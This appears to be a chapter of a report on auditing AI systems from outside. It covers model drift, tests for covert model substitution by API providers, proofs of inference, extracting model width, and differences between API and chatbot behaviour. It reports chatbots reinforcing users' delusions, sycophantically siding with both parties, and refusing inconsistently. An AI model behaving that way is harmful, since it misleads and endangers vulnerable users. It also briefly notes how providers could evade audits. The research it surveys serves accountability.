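In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers studying systemic risks in the EU two routes to data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 40(12) requires these companies to give eligible researchers access to data that is already public on their services. Under Article 40(4), researchers approved by a national regulator can also obtain non-public data. Detailed rules for non-public data requests took effect in October 2025. A chatbot falls under Article 40 only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform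 or search engine.

Both TikTok teams say that Article 40(12) permits them to use automated accounts in breach of the platform's terms. This is their interpretation of the provision, which requires platforms to share public data and doesn't mention fake accounts. The provision is also harder to apply to Pecher and colleagues' audit, because it concerns risks in the EU and all the audit's accounts appeared to be in the US. With access to non-public data, researchers could compare their simulated accounts' feeds with those of real users, which could help with the method's main scientific weakness.

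## Testing models through their APIs

Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times through its API, without having to invent users. For *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 143,955 replies for about $30. Researchers have tried to infer from such replies whether a model has changed, whether it is the one the customer paid for, and how wide its internal layers are.

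### Did GPT-4 get worse?

By the summer of 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered side by side through its API. GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

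All 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4 had changed its usual guess rather than lost an ability.

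A model's capability is what it can do, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Most capabilities come from the initial training, which takes months for the largest models. Companies then adjust behaviour through fine-tuning, which is much cheaper, so behaviour can change often while capabilities stay much the same. One study's coding test did not separate the two. The June version of GPT-4 added explanatory text around its programs, and the researchers checked only whether the whole reply would run, not whether the code was correct.

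Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test.

| Test of GPT-4 | March version | June version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites, with a request to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same 1,000 numbers, without that request | 59.6% | 51.0% |

The June version now scored about what it would have got by always answering "composite", which is nearly what it did. It gave that answer for 98.7% of the numbers. (The paper adds 49.9% and 48.8% and gets 99.7%.)

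The March version's score of 84% is harder to reconcile with the reply, because a model that called nearly everything prime would have scored about 50%. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases, but with harder numbers it often only appeared to do the work. Asked about 19,997, for example, it listed the primes up to 139 and said that none was a factor, without showing any division.

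The March version of GPT-4 did better on ordinary numbers, but this too may have been a difference in behaviour. It wrote an average of 638 characters per answer, while the June version wrote four, ignoring the request to think step by step. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the ability. Zaharia also confirmed to them that the study wasn't suggesting OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose.

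### What a drift test needs

The dispute suggests several requirements for a test of whether a model has changed:

- The questions need a mix of correct answers, so that a model can't score well by always giving the same one.
- Each question needs several wordings. Otherwise a change in how the model reacts to one phrase can look like a change in ability.
- The score has to measure what the researchers care about. For code, that usually means whether it works, not whether the reply contains anything else.
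- Some questions should be new, because a later version may have seen published ones in training.
- The researchers need to test the same version twice, to learn how much its answers vary by chance.

Researchers can easily overlook how often a model version disagrees with itself. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues reported that the same version did so 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 7%, about 35 of 500 answers would change even if the company had altered nothing, and the number could easily be 24 or 46 by chance. So 40 changed answers from a later version would not be evidence of drift. In another of the 2023 tests, which involved counting a special kind of number, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June, far too many to be chance.

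Drift isn't always so large. ChatLog, another project from 2023, recorded ChatGPT's performance over time on some common benchmarks and found that most shifts were below 5%.

The choice of model name also matters. A dated version, or snapshot, is supposed to stay fixed, so researchers can compare two snapshots by querying them on the same day with the same settings. But companies withdraw old snapshots, and in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months. A general name can switch to a newer model without notice. Researchers who use one have to save the old replies, because they may never be able to query the old model again.

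A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations as having reversed between the tests. An old safety test may therefore not apply to a current model with the same name. The paper also notes that none of the drift studies it reviews, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, reports the smallest change its method could detect. Even a clear reversal would not show whether OpenAI had replaced the model, fine-tuned it or changed something around it.

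### Whether customers get the model they pay for

Many companies sell access to models that someone else developed. Such a provider could save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Companies can also substitute models openly, as when Anthropic's classifiers passed some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem as a statistical test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x. Let P_actual(y|x) be the same probability for whatever answers the API. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

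- Honest provider: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all the prompts.
- Substitution: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some of them.

The auditor has only samples from two distributions of replies, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the advertised model, so statisticians call this a two-sample test. Its false alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest one. Both matter, since a test that never flags anyone has no false alarms but also no power.

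Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts and counts the replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. On standard settings, 1% of that model's replies are unusual. A provider secretly sends 10% of requests to a very different model, which gives unusual replies 40% of the time. The share of unusual replies is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. The table shows how often the auditor would flag this provider and three others.

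| Provider | Unusual replies | Expected number in 200 | Flagged if 6 or more | Flagged if 14 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, standard settings | 1% | 2 | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Substitutes a very different model for 10% | 4.9% | 9.8 | 93% | 12% |
| Substitutes a similar model for 10% | 1.9% | 3.8 | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| Honest, unusual settings | 4% | 8 | 81% | 3% |

With a threshold of six, the test looks excellent if every honest provider uses standard settings. It catches the first dishonest provider 93% of the time and has a false alarm rate of 2%. But it would also flag the honest provider with unusual settings 81% of the time. Raising the threshold to 14 protects that provider from false alarms, but the test then misses nearly all the substitution.

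### Tests that use only the text

Cai and colleagues tried several existing tests, often against quantisation, a subtle form of substitution in which the provider stores the model's weights with fewer bits. This saves memory and computing time but changes the model slightly.

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. Models usually gave the right family and developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. Their answers were much less reliable when they had a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which a provider can add.

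In earlier work, classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style could tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When Cai and colleagues used them to tell full-precision models from 8-bit versions, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

They also used a more general test, maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how alike the replies are within each sample and between the two samples:

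MMD² = similarity within the API sample + similarity within the reference sample − 2 × similarity between them

The test measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It uses these counts to calculate the difference between two samples of replies, which should be close to zero if one model wrote both. To find out how large the difference could be by chance, the researchers mixed the two samples, divided them at random and recalculated it 1,000 times. They set the false alarm rate at 5%. When an 8-bit version of the model supplied 20% of the replies, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, so it was about as likely to flag an honest provider as a dishonest one. For smaller models, the detection rate was below 20% even when the 8-bit version supplied every reply.

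Benchmarks were little better at detecting substitution. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit quantised version scored 77.8%. Such a small gap is hard to detect, but it also suggests that customers lose little on this kind of task. The researchers warn that quantisation could still affect safety or bias in ways that an exam doesn't measure.

To remove the randomness, the researchers made the models choose their most likely token every time, then looked for identical replies. Across 100 prompts, the replies from API providers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. Different chips and software make tiny calculation errors, which can change one token and therefore the rest of the reply.

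A dishonest provider can also try to evade an audit by recognising well-known test questions and sending those to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary requests.

### Why honest providers raise false alarms

Mei and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies designed their test to address the problem of unusual but honest settings. They studied two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies serve through the marketplace OpenRouter.

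Honest providers can change a model's replies in several ways, which they usually don't document. They may raise the temperature, so that the model chooses unlikely words more often. They may apply a presence penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. This reduces repetition but also leads the model to use words it would not otherwise have chosen. Or they may add a system prompt with instructions to, say, keep answers short and formal, which will seem odd for the question to an auditor who doesn't know about the prompt.

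All these settings affect every reply a little, whereas substituting another model for 10% of requests affects a few replies a lot. *API-TAIL* uses this difference. The auditor first runs each reply through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each token is, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a surprise of 6.9. The auditor then gives the whole reply a score:

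z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Next, the auditor recalculates the scores at different temperatures and chooses the temperature at which they balance out around zero across all the replies. This removes most of the shift in scores that legitimate settings cause. Replies from a different model should still stand out, so the auditor counts the replies that score above 3.

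If the scores followed a normal curve, honest batches of 200 replies would average about 0.3 replies scoring above 3. Real settings produce more, so the researchers simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 combinations of settings and chose a threshold that kept false alarms at or below about 5% in every combination. The test flagged a provider only if more than five to eight of the 200 replies scored above 3, depending on the model and reply length.

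The test had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 API services, or endpoints, that appeared to be honest, and the rate was below 1% on most of them. When the simulations left out the penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits of short replies, compared with 3.5% when they were included. This is because that endpoint seems to apply a presence penalty of about 1.5.

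The next table shows the test's power when a provider secretly replaces Qwen3.8-27B for 10% of 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
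| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same model served by different companies, so how a company serves the substitute can matter as much as which model it is. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the power from 33% to 62% for short replies from the outside provider, and from 69% to 93% for long ones. It made no difference in the case where the power was 0%. Even when the substitute answered a quarter of requests, the power in that case was only 7%.

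The test is still a clear improvement on earlier ones. The researchers adjusted a version of the similarity test that Cai and colleagues used so that it tolerated the same honest settings, and it then had no power against 10% substitution. Each audit also costs less than $0.16 in API charges.

The researchers had no dishonest providers to study, so they simulated them by mixing real replies from the substitute with replies they generated from the advertised model. They also couldn't prove that the 26 endpoints were honest. They excluded ten other endpoints, including some that added their own system prompts, ignored the requested temperature or used 4-bit weights. The test flagged one of these, which openly adds a system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so the 6.9% figure doesn't cover every honest provider.

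False alarms matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose five out of 100 providers substitute another model for 10% of requests. A test with 69% power and a 6.9% false alarm rate would flag about three of the five, along with about seven honest providers. Repeating the audit wouldn't clear all seven, because a provider's unusual settings could raise the alarm again. The auditor would have to ask the providers about their settings.

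Researchers also differ on what counts as the same model. Cai and colleagues treat an undisclosed 8-bit version as a substitution, while Mei and colleagues include 8-bit and even 4-bit weights among their legitimate settings. A statistical test can't determine which definition to use, but a contract could specify one.

The method also needs the advertised model's weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. An auditor could instead compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's own API, but would then have to trust the developer.

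### Proofs of inference

Statistical tests need many replies and can only show that a batch looks suspicious. Cryptography could show which model produced a single reply. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company and outside researchers presented FlashProve, a prototype that does this with a zkSNARK. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers used, which for an AI model are the weights.

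The process has three steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. When the model replies, the provider generates a proof that those weights produced the reply.
3. The user checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that creating the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip can then generate proofs for about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of about 1,000 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a user can check it in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model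 really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Proofs would solve several problems that statistics can't. They would work for closed models, because the weights stay secret. They would detect a close relative of the advertised model, such as the previous Qwen release, as reliably as a very different one. They would also help when evaluators get the real model and customers get something cheaper, because the evaluators could publish the fingerprint of the model they tested and customers could check the replies they receive against it.

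The main obstacle is that generating the proofs takes about 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model. Proving every reply would raise a provider's costs enormously, but it might not be necessary. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that the system creates proofs in batches after the model has replied. An auditor could therefore pick replies at random and demand proofs for those alone. If a provider had substituted another model for 10% of requests, 50 randomly chosen replies would include at least one substitute 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7 to 9% to the chip time. For this to work, the provider must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

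A fingerprint identifies a set of weights, but someone who has tested or inspected the model has to confirm that those weights belong to the model named on the price list. A proof also doesn't show that the model is safe or what data its developer used to train it.

FlashProve is also far from ready for everyday use. Each request can have at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many ordinary conversations. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the main security guarantees, partly because Claude helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit. But the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. According to Syzov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic is working on a system to confirm the identity of AI models* (2026), neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve.

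Two other approaches need less computation but more trust. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in one with 64 simultaneous requests, it processed only about 3% fewer tokens per second than it did without one. The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use the technology.

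The other approach is to watermark the short summaries of their reasoning that some models show to users, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. Later, the auditor counts the words to check which model wrote a summary. The method reliably detected substitute models of a different family or size, but was less reliable when someone rewrote the summaries. It also needs the provider's cooperation, and if separate systems write the summary and the answer, a genuine summary doesn't prove that the answer is genuine.

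### How outputs once revealed a model's width

In 2024, Carlini and co-authors and Finlayson and co-authors showed that an API could reveal part of a closed model's architecture. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The model then multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

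scores = W × h

Here h is the list of numbers, and W has one row for each token and one column for each number in h. A model may score 100,000 tokens using only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

A model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens might turn two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, into the token scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
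| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Third | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An outsider sees only the four scores in each row. But the third row is exactly twice the first minus the second, and the scores for any other prompt would also be a combination of the first two rows. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, the same as the hidden width.

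To find a real model's width, researchers collect scores for more prompts than the width they expect and find where the rank stops growing. Because of rounding errors, no row is an exact combination of the others, so they calculate singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. The singular values drop sharply once the number of directions exceeds the width.

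APIs didn't return the full list of scores, but some returned the log probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. A researcher could add a large bias to an unlikely token, see its log probability, and subtract the bias again:

score of token − score of reference token = difference in their log probabilities − bias

If a token with a bias of 30 had a log probability of −1 and the reference token had −2, the token scored 1 above the reference with the bias and 29 below it without. Researchers could reconstruct the hidden scores by repeating this for many tokens. Carlini and co-authors found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for Ada and Babbage, two small OpenAI models. Finlayson and co-authors estimated about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

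Cai and colleagues report that several major providers then removed or restricted the bias feature. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for at most 20 tokens at a time, and Anthropic's returned none. The method is still mathematically sound, but outsiders can no longer easily get the outputs it requires. The width would also reveal less about a current model's size, which depends on the number of layers and often on the number of specialised sub-networks.

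These restrictions also made auditing harder. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities gave much stronger evidence of a model's identity than text alone. They also found that an auditor with the full set of log probabilities could have used the model's width to check which model was answering.

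## Whether API results hold for the chatbots people use

Researchers mostly test models through APIs, while the public mostly uses chatbot apps and websites. Several teams have sent the same questions through both channels to see whether the answers differ.

### How the Stanford audit worked

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven systems between March 6 and May 24, 2026. The systems were ChatGPT with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking; Claude with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; and Gemini 3 Flash in its fast and thinking modes.

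The team used nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities, such as school maths and common sense. Together they have 28,659 questions, too many to ask through a web page, so the team used a published selection of 858. Two others, with 200 questions each, test social bias and expert knowledge. The ninth tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. It has 100 pairs of posts about personal disputes, with the poster in the right in one version and in the wrong in the other. A chatbot fails a pair if it tells both posters they are not at fault.

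The team created 11 new accounts and ran every question five times, with a fresh browser profile for each trial. It turned off memory, chat history and tools such as web search. Gemini's search couldn't be turned off, so the team asked Gemini in every prompt not to use it. Once every chatbot and API session was ready, the software submitted the same prompt to all of them within seconds, so a model update between the two tests can't explain the differences. The same program graded both sets of answers.

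The paper's main text says that the team asked every question in a new chat, but an appendix says that they asked the 200 bias questions one after another in a single session. When the team repeated the bias test on two systems with a new chat for each question, the scores changed by less than one point, so using a single session probably made little difference.

### Lower scores in the chatbots

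Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chatbots, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chatbots. The table shows the API's lead for each system in percentage points.

| System | Accuracy | Agreement between repeats |
| --- | --- | --- |
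| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The gap between API and chatbot accuracy varied more across benchmarks than across systems. It averaged 0.3 points on science exam questions and 11.9 on sycophancy. The average across the other eight benchmarks, excluding sycophancy, was about 2.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest single gap, on the sycophancy test, where it sided with both posters in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the chatbot. GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94% through the API to 75% in the chatbot on WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a blank.

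Scores were higher through the API in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, tied in four, and higher in the chatbot in seven. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on the bias test in the chatbot and 91.5% through the API. This reversed its ranking against the other ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored higher than it through the API but lower in the chatbot.

To compare rankings, the team used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The average across the benchmarks was 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 for expert knowledge, where the best system scored about 50 points more than the worst, but only 0.07 for school maths, where every API score was between 97.9% and 99.1%. With scores that close, the order could easily change even between two API tests, so the low maths correlation is weak evidence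 of a difference between channels.

According to the abstract, switching from the API to the chatbot can hurt performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". The gap between the API and the chatbot was 5.0 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking, similar to the average difference of 4.5 points between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off. But GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks, so going back a version would usually have raised the score.

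### Trying to reproduce the chatbot through the API

Researchers could keep using the API if they could copy a chatbot's settings into it. Wang and colleagues first added system prompts that people had circulated online as those of the real chatbots, though these may have been incomplete or out of date. The next table shows the sycophancy results for the five systems with such a prompt, as the share of pairs in which the system did not side with both posters.

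| System | API | API with system prompt | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking close to its chatbot score, pushed Gemini past its chatbot score and moved Claude Opus further from its own. Across all nine benchmarks, the paper reports an average gap between API and chatbot scores, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The 45 results in its table average 3.8 and 4.2. By either calculation, the prompts didn't close the accuracy gap, but they did make the API's answers vary about as much as the chatbots'.

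The team then varied the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning for four models on two benchmarks. Randomness had no significant effect on accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning had a significant effect in only one, where accuracy differed by 2.2 points. But the gaps between API and chatbot scores on those two benchmarks were already small, and the team didn't try these settings on WinoGrande or the sycophancy test. Turning off GPT-5.4's reasoning lowered its API score on WinoGrande from 94% to 85%, so less reasoning in the chatbot could explain part of its 19-point gap on that benchmark.

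The study's main limitation is that outsiders can't confirm that the two channels serve the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved version of the model's weights. The team matched models by their names in menus and documentation. If ChatGPT used a slightly different version of GPT-5.4 from the API, some of the gap would come from the model rather than the software around it. Model-substitution tests can't settle this without a trusted copy of the weights. The study also used Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT, so results might differ on a free plan.

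### Chatbots that reinforce delusions

Short exam questions are unlike the long personal conversations in which chatbots have encouraged people's delusions. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and channel. The AI model Kimi K2 played a trusting user who brought up conspiracy theories, pseudo-science or signs of mania. Two research assistants marked each reply for four harmful and four helpful behaviours and rated each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total rating per reply.

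| | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chatbot | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chatbot. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API, but with 14 conversations in each group, that difference could be due to chance. Harmful behaviour fell from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5 by 85% through the API and 69% in the chatbot. Helpful behaviour rose seventeenfold through the API but only by about a third in the chatbot, and the chatbot increase could be due to chance.

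The length of the test also matters. ChatGPT-4o's API and chatbot differed most at the start of a conversation, but by about turn 15 they reinforced delusions to a similar degree.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the API model used for ChatGPT-5 "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". But Kirgis and colleagues accessed the model through OpenRouter, which could account for some of the differences. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina stopped using OpenRouter after its results differed from those of developers' own APIs by up to ten points on a 100-point scale.

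### Product recommendations

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) studied shopping advice in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, using 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots. They sent each question three times to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the two matching APIs and Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI answer called an AI Overview, and collected 1,536 responses. The software sent the same question to the matching API as soon as a chatbot had answered, typically within a fifth of a second.

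The sources differed greatly. The next table shows what share of all the websites cited in two answers appeared in both.

| Answers compared | ChatGPT | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot and API | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Chatbot, repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The repeats show that much of the variation is unrelated to the channel. But answers from different channels, collected moments apart, had even less in common than repeats collected hours apart. In 61% of ChatGPT pairs and 43% of Gemini pairs, the chatbot and API cited no websites in common. The types of source also differed. ChatGPT's chatbot cited more technology magazines, while its API cited more manufacturers. Gemini's API was 44 percentage points more likely than its chatbot to cite YouTube.

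Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared product recommendations only between the consumer services, so their study doesn't show whether the APIs recommend different phones or laptops. ChatGPT's recommendations varied so much that two answers to the same question shared only 18% of the products named, though that figure is too low because the same phone could appear under different names. The team also used ChatGPT without logging in, which hid the model's name. When asked, the chatbot named the model the team had chosen for the API, but this is weak evidence that the two matched.

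### Which conclusions carry over

Two smaller studies help show what changes between channels and what stays the same. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through both ChatGPT and the API, three times each. The medical content was similar between channels. With GPT-5.3, answers from different channels shared 62% of the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals they added, compared with 65% for repeats within a channel. The level of care mentioned, such as self-care or an emergency department, didn't differ significantly between channels either.

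The style of the answers differed more, and the direction of the difference changed between models. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 76% of chatbot answers and 54% of API answers, while GPT-5.4 did so in 52% and 77%. Researchers therefore can't measure the gap once and use it to correct API results for the next model. Pu and colleagues also left out memory, earlier conversations and medical records, which could widen the gap for real users.

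Scarso and colleagues asked models from four companies to rate the scientific credibility of three claims from 0 to 100. Through both the API and the website, the models gave high scores to an accepted claim about evolution and low scores to a rejected one. Scores for the third claim, a pseudo-scientific argument for ethnic nationalism, differed between the two. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75 through the API but zero in 13 of 15 attempts on the website. Gemini 3 Pro gave it 15 through the API and 36 on the website. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 25 every time through the API but refused to rate it in all 15 attempts on the website.

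The tone of newer models also differs between the API and the chatbots. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which covers seven models including GPT-6-Luna, found that answers to psychological questionnaires were less hostile through the API.

These results suggest a rough rule:

| Conclusion from an API test | Does it hold for the chatbot? |
| --- | --- |
| The model can do this kind of task | Usually |
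| It knows a settled fact | Usually |
| One model is far more accurate than another | Usually |
| One model is slightly more accurate than another | Test the chatbot |
| It flatters, refuses or reinforces delusions at a certain rate | Test the chatbot |
| It cites certain websites | Test the chatbot |
| It hasn't changed since the last test | Test the chatbot |

"Far more accurate" could mean a lead of about ten points. In the Stanford audit, excluding sycophancy, API and chatbot scores differed by five points or less in 51 of 56 combinations. But GPT-5.4 Thinking's score fell 19 points on WinoGrande, so even a ten-point lead may not always be enough.

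The last row shows a change over time that a researcher monitoring only the API would have missed. On the website, Grok 4's ratings of the nationalist claim ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025. Two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75, while the API average had stayed at 24.8.

### What testing the chatbot costs

Running a full test in the chatbot itself is slow. Wang and colleagues asked no more than 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies or triggering their bot detection. At that rate, one system's 7,290 questions would take about six days of nonstop testing, and asking all 28,659 questions from the six general benchmarks five times would take about four months. For *API-TAIL*, Mei and colleagues collected roughly that many replies through APIs for about $30.

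The software also needs constant maintenance. One chatbot turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the Stanford team's program had to enter the text another way. Kirgis and colleagues avoided automation, but their assistants had to copy 560 messages into ChatGPT by hand.

Chatbot tests are also harder to repeat. Researchers usually can't fix the exact version or the randomness, and accounts may differ. When the Stanford team checked three ChatGPT accounts, scores on the bias test ranged from 90.7% to 93.9%. That spread was wider than the gap between the chatbot and the API on the same test, though it could be due to chance. Saving every page, as the team did, at least lets others check the grading after the chatbot changes.

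Researchers can save effort by running the full test through the API and only a random sample of the questions in the chatbot, with repeats in both. If answers differ more between the API and the chatbot than between repeats, the API results don't hold for the chatbot.

Automated chatbot tests may breach the companies' terms of service, as audits with simulated accounts do. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the EU's rules on researchers' access to data and may give them another way to study it.

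Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health chatbots provide an API that reproduces what consumers get. That API would need to include more than the model consumers use. For example, ChatGPT reroutes sensitive messages, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers can't test this at scale through OpenAI's API.

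## Vendor claims checked against measured performance

Researchers have sometimes had enough access to test a vendor's public claims, including claims about legal research tools, a hospital alarm that predicts sepsis and pymetrics' hiring software. In each case the measured performance looked worse than the claim, partly because the researchers and the vendor had measured different things.

### Legal research tools

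Most US lawyers research the law using LexisNexis or Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns. In 2023 both services added AI tools that answer questions in plain English. These tools search a legal database and give the passages they find to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The companies advertised RAG as a remedy for invented citations, which had already got lawyers who used ChatGPT into trouble with judges. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to "nearly zero".

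Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions:

- 80 were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam.
- 70 had answers that depend on the court or the date, for example because a later case overruled an earlier one.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

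The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them (with one exception), so they couldn't choose the ones that made the tools fail. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated queries, so the team pasted each question into the products by hand.

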